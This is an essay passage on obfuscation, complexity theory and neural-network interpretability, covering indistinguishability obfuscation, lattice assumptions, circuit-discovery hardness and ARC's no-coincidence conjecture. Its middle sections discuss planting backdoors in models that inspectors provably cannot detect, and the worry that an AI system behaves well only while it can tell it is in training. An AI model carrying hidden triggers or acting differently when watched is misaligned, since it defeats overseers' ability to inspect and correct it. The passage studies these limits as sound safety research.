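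A stronger version of the result shows that some programs are almost impossible to learn from queries, yet an efficient procedure can rebuild their original source code from any program that behaves the same way, however obfuscated. If factoring large numbers is hard, such programs exist even among circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate is the neuron that Minsky and Papert studied, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. So, if factoring is hard, some fairly shallow networks compute functions that nobody could obfuscate perfectly.

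The paper describes these counterexamples as "somewhat contrived", and the theorem doesn't mean that every program can be read. In a later essay for non-specialists, Barak contrasts well-defined security with what he calls fuzzy security. Well-defined security starts from an exact statement of what a scheme must guarantee. In fuzzy security, an inventor makes vague claims for a scheme, people use it until somebody breaks it, and the inventor then adjusts it. He thought obfuscation was still fuzzy because no one had a good definition of what an obfuscator should guarantee.

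### The best that any obfuscator could do

The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker definition, which turned out to be achievable. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, an indistinguishability obfuscator produces versions of them that no efficient observer can tell apart. If the two XOR networks, the plain one with its visible counter and the one with shuffled and rescaled neurons, were converted to circuits of equal size and obfuscated, nobody could efficiently work out which network a given result came from.

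An obfuscator of this kind could still output a perfectly readable circuit. Barak and colleagues describe a very slow one that lists all the circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the right function. It therefore turns equivalent circuits into the same circuit, as required, but that circuit may be easy to read.

An obfuscator that runs efficiently has a much better guarantee. Suppose M is the least readable version of a program possible at a certain size. If we pad an ordinary version of the same program with idle gates until it is as big as M, then obfuscate both, the two results are indistinguishable, so an observer can learn the same things from either. Anyone with M could run the obfuscator on it herself, so an observer can learn nothing from the obfuscated ordinary version that she couldn't learn from M.

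In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum turned this property into a definition and proved that, for efficient obfuscators, it is equivalent to indistinguishability. They also warned that it gives no absolute guarantee about what stays hidden. If every version of a program reveals a secret, as with the lock and checker, the obfuscated version will reveal it too.

The same argument shows why an explanation may not be much use even if it exists. A program might have a short, tidy version with a comment beside every gate. But once someone pads and obfuscates that version, an efficient observer can't tell the result from an obfuscated version of the most convoluted program that computes the same function. The observer may know that a tidy version exists and still have no efficient way to find it.

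### What the construction rests on

For years nobody knew whether efficient indistinguishability obfuscators existed. Cryptographers proposed many, each relying on assumptions invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of those assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction that relies only on the difficulty of problems people had already studied for other reasons. It makes four assumptions, each of which is that no efficient observer can do a particular task.

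| Assumption | What an efficient observer supposedly cannot do |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Tell sums of secret numbers, each with a small error added, from random numbers |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) | Do the same when most of the sums are exact and a few are completely wrong |
| Local pseudorandom generator | Tell a long string of bits from a random one, when each bit depends on only a few bits of a shorter secret string |
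| SXDH | Tell g^(xy) from a random power of g, given g^x and g^y, in either of two linked number systems |

In a small example of LWE, the secret is the pair 3 and 5, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The sum 2·3 + 4·5 is 26, which leaves a remainder of 9, but the published value is 10 because it includes an error of 1. If the values were exact, two such sums would usually be enough to find the secret with school algebra. With hundreds of secret numbers and a small error in every sum, the usual method of eliminating unknowns makes the errors accumulate until they obscure the answer.

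Earlier researchers had shown that three of the four assumptions were nearly sufficient. They still needed a generator of random-looking bits that never multiplies more than two secret values together. Jain and colleagues made one by hiding the generator's secret input under LPN noise. Errors in LPN are rare, so the generator can include a compact set of corrections for them.

The theorem is that the obfuscator exists if all four assumptions hold in a strong, "subexponential" form. This means that, for some fixed c above zero, even an observer who spends 2^(n^c) steps on a problem of size n must have almost no success. Nobody has proved any of the four assumptions.

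Obfuscation is also far from practical. In June 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, conceded that a secure and usable version was still out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*.

LWE, one of the four assumptions, belongs to lattice cryptography, named after regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, an AI model at Anthropic found a new attack on lattice problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, identified the affected problems as Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which a quantum computer could now solve in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a power of log n. That is much faster than the subexponential assumption allows, so a similar attack on plain LWE would break the 2020 proof.

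But the attack doesn't apply to plain LWE, because it exploits the extra algebraic structure that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE add to their lattices for efficiency. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain LWE, and that other results in the same release strengthen the case for them. Even against structured lattices, the attack is only of theoretical interest for now, since it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations for the smallest settings of the US standards.

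The panel mentions a separate attack on structured lattices, which runs on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Even if an attack that slow worked against plain LWE, the assumption could still hold, because its exponent c can be as small as you like.

In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0*, Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed LWE from the list of assumptions. Both of their constructions use number systems in which a large quantum computer could recover x from g^x by Shor's algorithm, so neither ever offered protection from an observer with such a machine.

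According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, British officials confirmed in December that someone had found a new weakness in algorithms now in use, but wouldn't name the algorithms. The weakness may or may not be related to SXDH.

### Looking for a backdoor in code you can read

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors to study how much such an obfuscator, if it exists, could hide from someone inspecting a model. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost exactly as before on everything else.

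An attacker and a defender play a game. The attacker chooses a way of drawing random inputs and a function f from some agreed class, such as all decision trees below a certain size. A trigger input is then drawn at random. The attacker next chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a small fraction ε of random inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which after seeing the function's full description.

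The trigger has to be chosen at random after f is chosen. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already behaved oddly at the trigger and create f* by removing the oddity, and the defender couldn't tell which of the two was the original. The game is about one particular input because Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, in some settings, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect by examining the model alone.

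How well a defender with unlimited computing time can do depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For a single threshold neuron with two real-valued inputs, it is 3. A straight line can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it can't divide any set of four points in all sixteen. For example, no line separates the two "yes" corners of the XOR problem from the two "no" corners.

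If d is the VC dimension, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − d·ε, up to a constant factor in the second term, and never below one half, since she can always guess. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, she fails roughly one time in a million. If it affects one input in a thousand, she is no longer guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because they seldom show up in the random samples the defender uses to check a function. She runs the function she was given on a modest number of random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. She repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. When the backdoor is rare, the new functions behave like the original function without the backdoor, so she rejects the function she was given if its output on the suspicious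 input differs from the majority's.

Learning the fresh function this way can take exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that an efficient procedure can learn any function in the class from random examples, with high probability and to any desired accuracy. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable by the same method of relearning and voting.

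The defender can sometimes do better by reading the mechanism. In a decision tree whose inputs are random bits, only about one input in a billion reaches a particular answer that lies 30 yes-or-no questions down. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a long path in either the original or the altered tree, and random inputs rarely follow long paths in a tree of limited size. So the defender counts the questions on the suspicious input's path and rejects the input if there are too many. This check takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no examples.

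For general circuits, however, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, then for every efficient defender there is some attacker against whom she can't do noticeably better than a coin toss, even though she has the whole circuit and, half the time, the trigger itself. The same is true of neural networks in general, because gates can be converted to neurons.

An observer who could explain one of these altered circuits would see that part of it exists to treat one input differently, and would win the game. So for the circuits in this proof, failure to detect the backdoor also means failure to explain the circuit. The proof is much stronger evidence of opacity than a list of failed attempts, because it covers efficient methods nobody has thought of yet. But it applies to circuits that a skilled attacker chose for the purpose, and most of the networks people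 want to understand have no such attacker.

### Who can still see through it

An obfuscated program has to keep working, so anyone who can run it can still test it. No obfuscator could hide what the XOR network does, because trying its four possible inputs reveals it. Testing is much worse at finding rare exceptions. If a lock takes a 100-bit password, a tester who tried a billion passwords a second for the whole age of the universe would cover less than a thousandth of them. Barak makes a related point with a "hopeful adder", a function that usually returns the sum of two numbers. If it passes months of ordinary use, it will probably keep working for ordinary users, but a hacker will look for the strange inputs that no tester tried.

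Besides testing the program, an observer with unlimited time can try every possible original program with every random choice the obfuscator might have made, and list the combinations that produce the obfuscated code. If the obfuscation method is public, her list will include the true original. The search is finite, but for any realistic program it would take far longer than the universe has existed.

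Even a cleverer obfuscator probably couldn't fool an observer with unlimited computing time. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that if an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator could do so, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, and most complexity theorists think these classes are all different. The result holds even for an obfuscator that only has to handle very simple formulas, which are lists of conditions with three variables in each.

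The person who made the program doesn't need to search, since she has the original. In the backdoor proof, the attacker builds the circuit around a secret key, and Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the key could easily spot the trigger.

None of this is full inscrutability, because at least one person already knows how the program works. The proofs establish something like Humphreys's essential opacity, but it comes from limits on the observer's computing time rather than limits of the human mind. They also depend on assumptions that a new algorithm could disprove.

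### Could training hide a program by accident?

In every case so far, someone wanted to hide something. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, hypothesises that ordinary safety training could act as an obfuscator, and quotes the obvious objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer". SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of examples.

This is a good objection. An indistinguishability obfuscator has many parts that must fit together exactly, and an incomplete one hides nothing. Gradient descent usually favors only changes that reduce the network's errors, so it would not favor a partly built obfuscator or even a finished one.

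The backdoor proof also uses functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers design these functions so that no efficient procedure can learn them from examples of their inputs and outputs. Training is an efficient procedure, so it can't learn them this way if the design is sound.

An observer with the same examples could train her own network to behave like the original, but she might understand neither, so this doesn't show that trained networks must be legible. Christiano and colleagues have a similar worry about defences that rely on relearning. Their underlying concern is an AI system that behaves well only while it can tell that it is in training. If training produced that behaviour, it is doubtful that more training of the same kind would expose it.

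They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the construction in their proof, but much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense. A small example by Thomas Read, which they include, shows how little this takes. Start with a formula that answers 1 when x3 and x4 are both on. Now compare it with this one, where letters side by side mean AND:

((x1 OR x4x2)x2 OR x4x3)x3

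The two agree on fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs and differ only when x1, x2 and x3 are on and x4 is off. Read's formula extends to any number of inputs, and with 100 of them the exception is a single case out of 2^100. An inspector would not catch it by watching for gates that receive some very unusual combination of signals, because on random inputs every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. But if she multiplies out the brackets, the formula becomes x1x2x3 OR x3x4, and the exception is easy to see.

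This example involves no cryptography, and school algebra is enough to untangle it. A large trained network could contain many such tangles without anyone having put them there. Their security would be what Barak calls fuzzy, because no theorem would guarantee it and someone could find a better rewriting method at any time that untangles them.

The builders of a network also have more information than the defender in the game. They can keep training records, which Christiano and colleagues suggest may be enough to find a trigger despite the obfuscation. These records would help the builders in roughly the way the secret key would help the defender.

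But a trained network differs from an obfuscated program in that no one ever wrote a readable version of it. An obfuscated program began as code that a person wrote, so a readable version exists and at least one person has had it. A network's builders can hand over every record they have, and those records still won't include an explanation of how it works. If a short explanation exists, someone will have to find it, and the search can take a great deal of computation even when nobody has hidden anything.

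## What complexity theory shows about the cost of explanation

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. People who cite it in arguments about neural networks often confuse three different limits. Some questions have no general method for answering them. Others have a method, but it would take too long to be practical. And sometimes the answer is too long for a person to understand.

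### Questions with no general method

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial questions with the same answer for all programs. These results don't imply that neural networks are beyond analysis, even though neural networks are programs.

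But an ordinary image network always stops, because it has a fixed number of layers, and it has finitely many possible inputs. For example, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels. An observer with unlimited time could run the network on all of them and answer any question about its outputs. She could then repeat this for every possible set of deleted neurons.

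Continuous inputs don't change this much. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that each ReLU neuron is either on or off. For a fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in a given region produces a given kind of output. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n combinations to check.

Turing's theorem applies to networks with unlimited memory or running time. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network that feeds its activations back into itself can simulate any computer program if those activations can be fractions of any length. The theorem would apply in much the same way to a language model that could write notes forever and reread all of them. Real networks store each number with a fixed number of digits, and a language model can look back over only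 a limited amount of text. Without external memory or randomness, such a machine must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever.

An undecidable question about programs doesn't make any particular program inscrutable. For example, a program could go through every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and stop if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them that the program will run forever, but a student can understand everything it does.

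### Questions that take too long to answer

A method that needs 10^236 runs is impractical, so complexity theorists study which problems have efficient methods. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables meets every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x1 is on, or x2 is on, or x3 is off". Checking a proposed setting is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds a working setting quickly when one exists.

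A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as 3-SAT does. Most experts believe no NP-hard problem has an efficient method, though no one has proved it. "Efficient" here means efficient even in the worst case, so an NP-hard problem may still be easy for most inputs.

Katz and colleagues proved that one question about ReLU networks is NP-complete. Given a network and some linear limits on its inputs and outputs, is there an allowed input that produces an allowed output? Their proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a network. If a, b and c are the three parts of a condition, each 1 when true and 0 when false, the network computes

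1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

For each condition, the network computes a value that is 0 if all three of the condition's statements are false and 1 otherwise, then adds up these values. With n conditions, the total can reach n only if some setting meets them all, so anyone who could quickly tell whether the network ever outputs n could quickly solve 3-SAT.

Like the network built on a one-way function, this one isn't opaque. It has one ReLU for each condition, so we can explain every neuron from how the network was built, even if nobody can quickly find an input that produces an n.

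Despite the worst case, Katz and colleagues were also able to check 45 real networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2^300 combinations, but their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. It proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close and on a collision course.

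In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard such questions are to answer for different kinds of model, to test the common belief that simple models are easier to interpret than deep networks. The models take binary inputs and answer yes or no. They include decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees.

| Question about a model's answer | Decision diagram | Single neuron | ReLU network with several layers |
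|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs whose values settle the answer? | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do the values of these particular inputs settle the answer? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

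coNP is like NP, except that the quickly checkable evidence is for a "no" answer. Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. Experts believe both are harder than NP.

For the XOR network with its first input on and its second off, the answers are easy to find. Changing one input changes the output. Neither input alone determines the output, so the smallest sufficient set contains both. If we fix only the first input, one of the two settings of the second gives "yes".

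Multilayer networks are never easier to explain than the simpler models, as is commonly believed. But whether decision trees or single neurons are easier depends on the question. Finding a small sufficient set is hard even for decision trees, which most people consider readable, and exact counting is hard for a single neuron, which nobody would call a black box when its weights are written out. Barceló and colleagues also show that an approximate count for a single neuron is easy to compute. They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that their analysis covers only worst cases.

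Using these results to measure opacity raises another problem. All four questions are about which outputs go with which inputs, so their answers are the same for the plain XOR network and the rescaled one. A question has to refer to a network's parts to capture how the network works.

### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out some piece of its computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard several versions of this search are.

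Given a network, one input and a number u, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most u neurons gives the same output for that input after all the others are deleted. If the same set has to match the network on every input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether deleting at most u neurons can change the output for one input is also NP-complete. These problems stay hard in shallow networks, and under the usual assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee finding even a set close to the smallest size.

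Other searches are easy. One is to find neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another. Another is to find a circuit that works for a given input, along with one neuron that it can't do without. A researcher can list the neurons in any order and consider deleting them one at a time. The output is right at the start and wrong by the end, so at least one deletion must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a deletion in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that deletion form the circuit, but it may still contain any number of neurons it doesn't need.

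Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what popular automated methods achieve. That would explain why the resulting circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on inputs outside the test set.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a method that finds circuits with guarantees but takes much more computing time than testing on samples. It uses a verification program, a descendant of tools like Reluplex, to check whether the network and a candidate circuit, given the same input, can produce outputs that differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a small region around an image. The method deletes a component only if the program shows that they cannot. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the usual method of testing on samples took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19 per cent of these circuits agreed with the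 network throughout the region. The verified search took about ten minutes and found circuits of about 16 neurons, all of which agreed throughout.

A verified circuit can still be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which three components compute x2, x1 and x1, and the output is the XOR of all three. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is always x2. Deleting any one component can change the output, but deleting both copies of x1 together does not. A search that only tries single deletions would therefore stop too early. The paper gives conditions that rule this out, and a slower method that can find the smallest circuit. Neither works on the largest models, because current verification programs can't handle them.

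*Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), offers another guarantee, for somewhat larger models. A researcher may get a different circuit after swapping a few of her examples. To address this, the method runs any circuit-finding program on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that the program selects nearly every time. With high confidence, those choices would be the same for any set of examples that differs from the original by a few edits. The method works for the language model GPT-2 and for several image networks. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit is correct, because a program that makes the same mistake on every subset would still pass.

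Researchers are also reducing the computation the search requires. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for language models that runs in polynomial time, so it can't find the smallest circuit in every case unless P = NP. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead test whether two models solve a task in the same way, without first working out what that way is. They tested language models on finishing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights matched one with 160 million, as earlier researchers had found by examining both. If the test is reliable, researchers could study the small model and apply the explanation to the large one.

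These methods are consistent with the hardness results because each gives up something, such as finding the smallest circuit, covering all inputs, or running quickly. A circuit is also only the start of an explanation, because it shows which neurons to study but not what they do.

### Functions with no short description

Even with unlimited time to search, an observer might find that no short explanation exists. A simple counting argument shows that most functions have no short explanation.

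A yes-or-no function of ten bits gives an answer for each of 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Any language for describing them in bits has fewer than 2^1000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, and each describes at most one function. These descriptions therefore cover fewer than one function in 2^24, or about one in 17 million. Nearly all the functions have no description much shorter than the full table of 1,024 answers.

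The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. High Kolmogorov complexity doesn't mean that anything is hidden. If someone filled in a table by tossing a coin, an observer who has read the table and knows about the coin isn't missing an explanation, because there is no reason for any particular entry.

The count also has little bearing on trained networks, because training doesn't pick a function at random from all the possible ones. Suppose a network learns 900 of the answers in the coin-toss table. The other 124 are still coin tosses, so we should expect it to get about half of them right. A network that does much better than chance on examples left out of its training must have picked up some regularity, and most functions have none. Earlier work cited in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*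 (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) suggests that even untrained ReLU networks, with random weights, tend to compute simple functions.

Some trained networks have short descriptions. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine the whole network. These would fit into a short program, however many weights the network has. For a language model, the description would also have to include the training text.

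Like other training records, though, such a description isn't an explanation. Running it would repeat the whole training and give an observer only the weights she already had.

Nobody can prove that a particular large network has no short description, so nobody can prove such a network fully inscrutable by proving that its weights are incompressible. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms has a fixed limit, and that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a specific string's Kolmogorov complexity is above it. Without that limit, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some string has no description shorter than a billion bits, and then print that string. The program would itself be a much shorter description of the string, which contradicts the proof.

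### Two conjectures about what is inside

The counting argument leaves open whether the functions that networks do learn have mechanisms anyone could describe. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, suspects that they often don't. He introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s for processes that have no shortcut, so that the only way to learn the result is to go through more or less every step. His favourite example, rule 30, acts on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1:

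new cell = left neighbour XOR (old cell OR right neighbour)

Starting from a single 1, the first rows of the cellular automaton Rule 30 are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The left edge soon becomes regular, but the middle has looked random in every run so far. By contrast, 3^x mod 17 has a shortcut, repeated squaring.

For his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained small systems built from rules of this kind by making random changes and keeping those that did not worsen performance. The systems learned their tasks, but in ways he could not summarise. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of the bricks an engineer would use. On this view, training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together, and there may be no general explanation of why they work.

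This is a reasonable guess about some networks, but Wolfram supports it with examples, not a theorem. It also confuses prediction with explanation. We don't need a shortcut to find an image network's output, because running the network once takes a fraction of a second. Rule 30 is hard to predict even though its whole mechanism fits on one line. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain some regularities that people can describe, so what matters is whether those regularities include the behaviour we care about.

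The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, expects that they do. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a precise conjecture about programs built from logic gates.

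The programs are reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the program behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about one chance in 2^n of giving an output that also does, so the chance that none of them did would be about

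(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

With n = 10, about a thousand of the roughly one million inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is around one in 10^445. Yet some programs do have the property. One has it for the obvious reason that it flips every bit, so final zeros always become ones.

According to the conjecture, there is always a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is an efficient checking program V, which reads a reversible program C and a string of advice, such that

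1. for every C with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept, and
2. for 99 per cent of random reversible programs, no advice makes V accept.

The second condition allows V some mistakes. Requiring 100 per cent instead of 99 per cent would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. ARC also chose property P carefully. An earlier version used programs that always output 1, but a checker could test those without advice by running them on a few random inputs.

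The conjecture implies that good advice exists, but not that anyone can find it efficiently. The advice also only has to be usable by V, and the Alignment Research Center states that it isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand. If the conjecture were true, large networks could still be opaque to every human, although it would be harder to believe that they were fully inscrutable.

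Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if it were false, this would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common" and that AI models probably contain some. They are agnostic about whether it is true. They also propose a version for neural networks with random weights and an S-shaped activation function called tanh. In this version, the coincidence is that no input of 1s and −1s produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They show that outputs for different inputs are nearly independent in wide tanh networks, but not in ordinary ReLU ones.

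As stated, though, their version seems to need a repair. A network with n inputs and n outputs has 2^n such inputs, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an all-negative output, so on average one input per network does. By a rough count, about 37 per cent of random networks would have the supposedly rare property, and no checker could accept all of those and still reject 99 per cent of networks. The property would be rare again if it applied to only half of the outputs.

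Neither Wolfram's idea nor ARC's conjecture appears to have been settled by December 2026. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that in experiments with small reversible programs, those with property P had an obvious structure that explained it. That is encouraging, but we would expect reasons to be easiest to spot in small programs. A 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that a slightly weaker form of ARC's conjecture would imply much stronger forms, given an extra assumption.

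The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved on to a more practical goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes it as estimating a network's typical outputs from its weights at least as well as by running the network on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written about a year after ARC adopted this goal, reports a method that does better than random sampling for simple layered networks, on average over random weights. The harder part is using the structure of trained weights, which are not random. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

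### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness does not show that any particular network is hard to explain, because for each network, some very short program prints the smallest circuit. The difficulty is finding that program. The hard networks in the proofs are also built to encode logic puzzles chosen for the purpose, rather than trained by gradient descent on photographs or text.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some internal structure that makes good circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods give inconsistent results and often miss part of what the network does. But the results of Hadad and colleagues suggest that, at least in small image networks, small and reliable circuits exist and sampling failed to find them because its tests were too weak. When they replaced sampling with verification, they got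 circuits that were only slightly larger and held throughout the region they tested. Nobody can yet run the same comparison on a large language model.

A theorem about trained networks would require an exact account of what gradient descent tends to produce, which no one has. For now, the best evidence comes from training networks small enough to analyze completely.

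## Experiments on how training produces structure nobody designed

The training program is short and readable, but it produces a network whose workings nobody wrote down. People who study complex systems call this emergence, meaning that many simple local steps produce organised structure no one specified. They disagree about whether emergent structure has to be hard to understand. Small networks are a good place to check, because researchers can train hundreds of them on a task they understand completely and then measure every part.

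### What emergence implies

In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a property of a system as weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but people can derive it only by simulating the system. One of his examples is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. That number follows from the rules, but nobody knows how to get it without running the game.

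Trained networks fit this definition well. The final weights follow from the starting weights, the examples and the update rule, but in practice the only way to find them is to train the network. This limits what anyone can predict about a network before it is trained, but has much less bearing on what people can understand afterwards. The R-pentomino, for example, also produces gliders, five-cell patterns that reappear one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Nothing in the rules describes gliders, but once someone has spotted one, it is easy to work through the four steps on squared paper.

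The policy writer Dean Ball goes further in *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He compares neural networks with markets, crystals, evolution and brains, which he calls emergent orders: organised systems that develop with no central organiser. They come from a long search for whatever works, and he thinks they are "almost always inscrutable". Ball expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but he doubts that anyone will explain them completely. He cites Wolfram's view that machine learning would lose much of its power if its products had to be understandable.

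Not all of Ball's examples support him. Crystals form without an organiser, but physicists can explain why table salt forms cubes. The comparison also doesn't distinguish a network in training from a trained one. A market keeps adapting as people and prices change, and a network keeps adapting during training. But a trained network usually has fixed weights and computes the same function each time, so a researcher can run one input a million times and change a single weight each time, which an economist can't do with a market.

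A defender of the comparison could reply that the finished network is an emergent order that has stopped changing. Genes are also fixed products of evolution, and many have several unrelated effects and no simple description. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't settle whether a particular network has a simple description, which researchers can investigate.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses "emergence" in almost the opposite way. It counts a system as emergent only if the system has a new, shorter description that leaves out the microscopic details and still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can use a few quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without following any molecules. Emergence in this sense makes complicated systems understandable. A network that had it would have an explanation, unlike one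 that had only stored a vast number of separate details.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. Water is an example of the first, because its complicated behaviour comes from simple, identical parts. A language model is an example of the second. Training adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous amount of text, so the model's complicated behaviour may just reflect the complexity of that text. They conclude that nobody can establish emergence in a language model from its behaviour alone.

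Much of the research on language models relies on behaviour. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Researchers often call such a jump an "emergent ability". CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* distinguishes this usage from the older idea of emergence in complex systems. Krakauer and colleagues object that a jump in a score doesn't show that anything inside the model has reorganised, and some jumps become gradual when researchers use a finer-grained score.

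Krakauer and colleagues find OthelloGPT more interesting. It was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers then found a representation of the board in its activations. But another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it first seemed. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete.

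### Why training doesn't favour readable networks

Gradient descent only lowers the loss, and the usual loss doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the computation. Each update changes every weight to suit the current values of the others, so each weight adapts to whatever arbitrary values the others happen to have. Training has no step that merges two neurons that happen to start out doing nearly the same job, or that splits one neuron that happens to help with two unrelated jobs. Once the loss reaches zero, the gradient is zero too, and the weights stop changing however tangled they are.

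This would matter less if each task had only one good set of weights. Even XOR has more than one method, though. Besides the counting network from the first section, this one also works:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

This network compares its two inputs and outputs 1 when they differ. It differs from the counting network in its method, not only in its weights. Both networks have zero error on all four input combinations, so gradient descent would leave either one unchanged. The random starting weights determine which one it reaches, if it reaches either.

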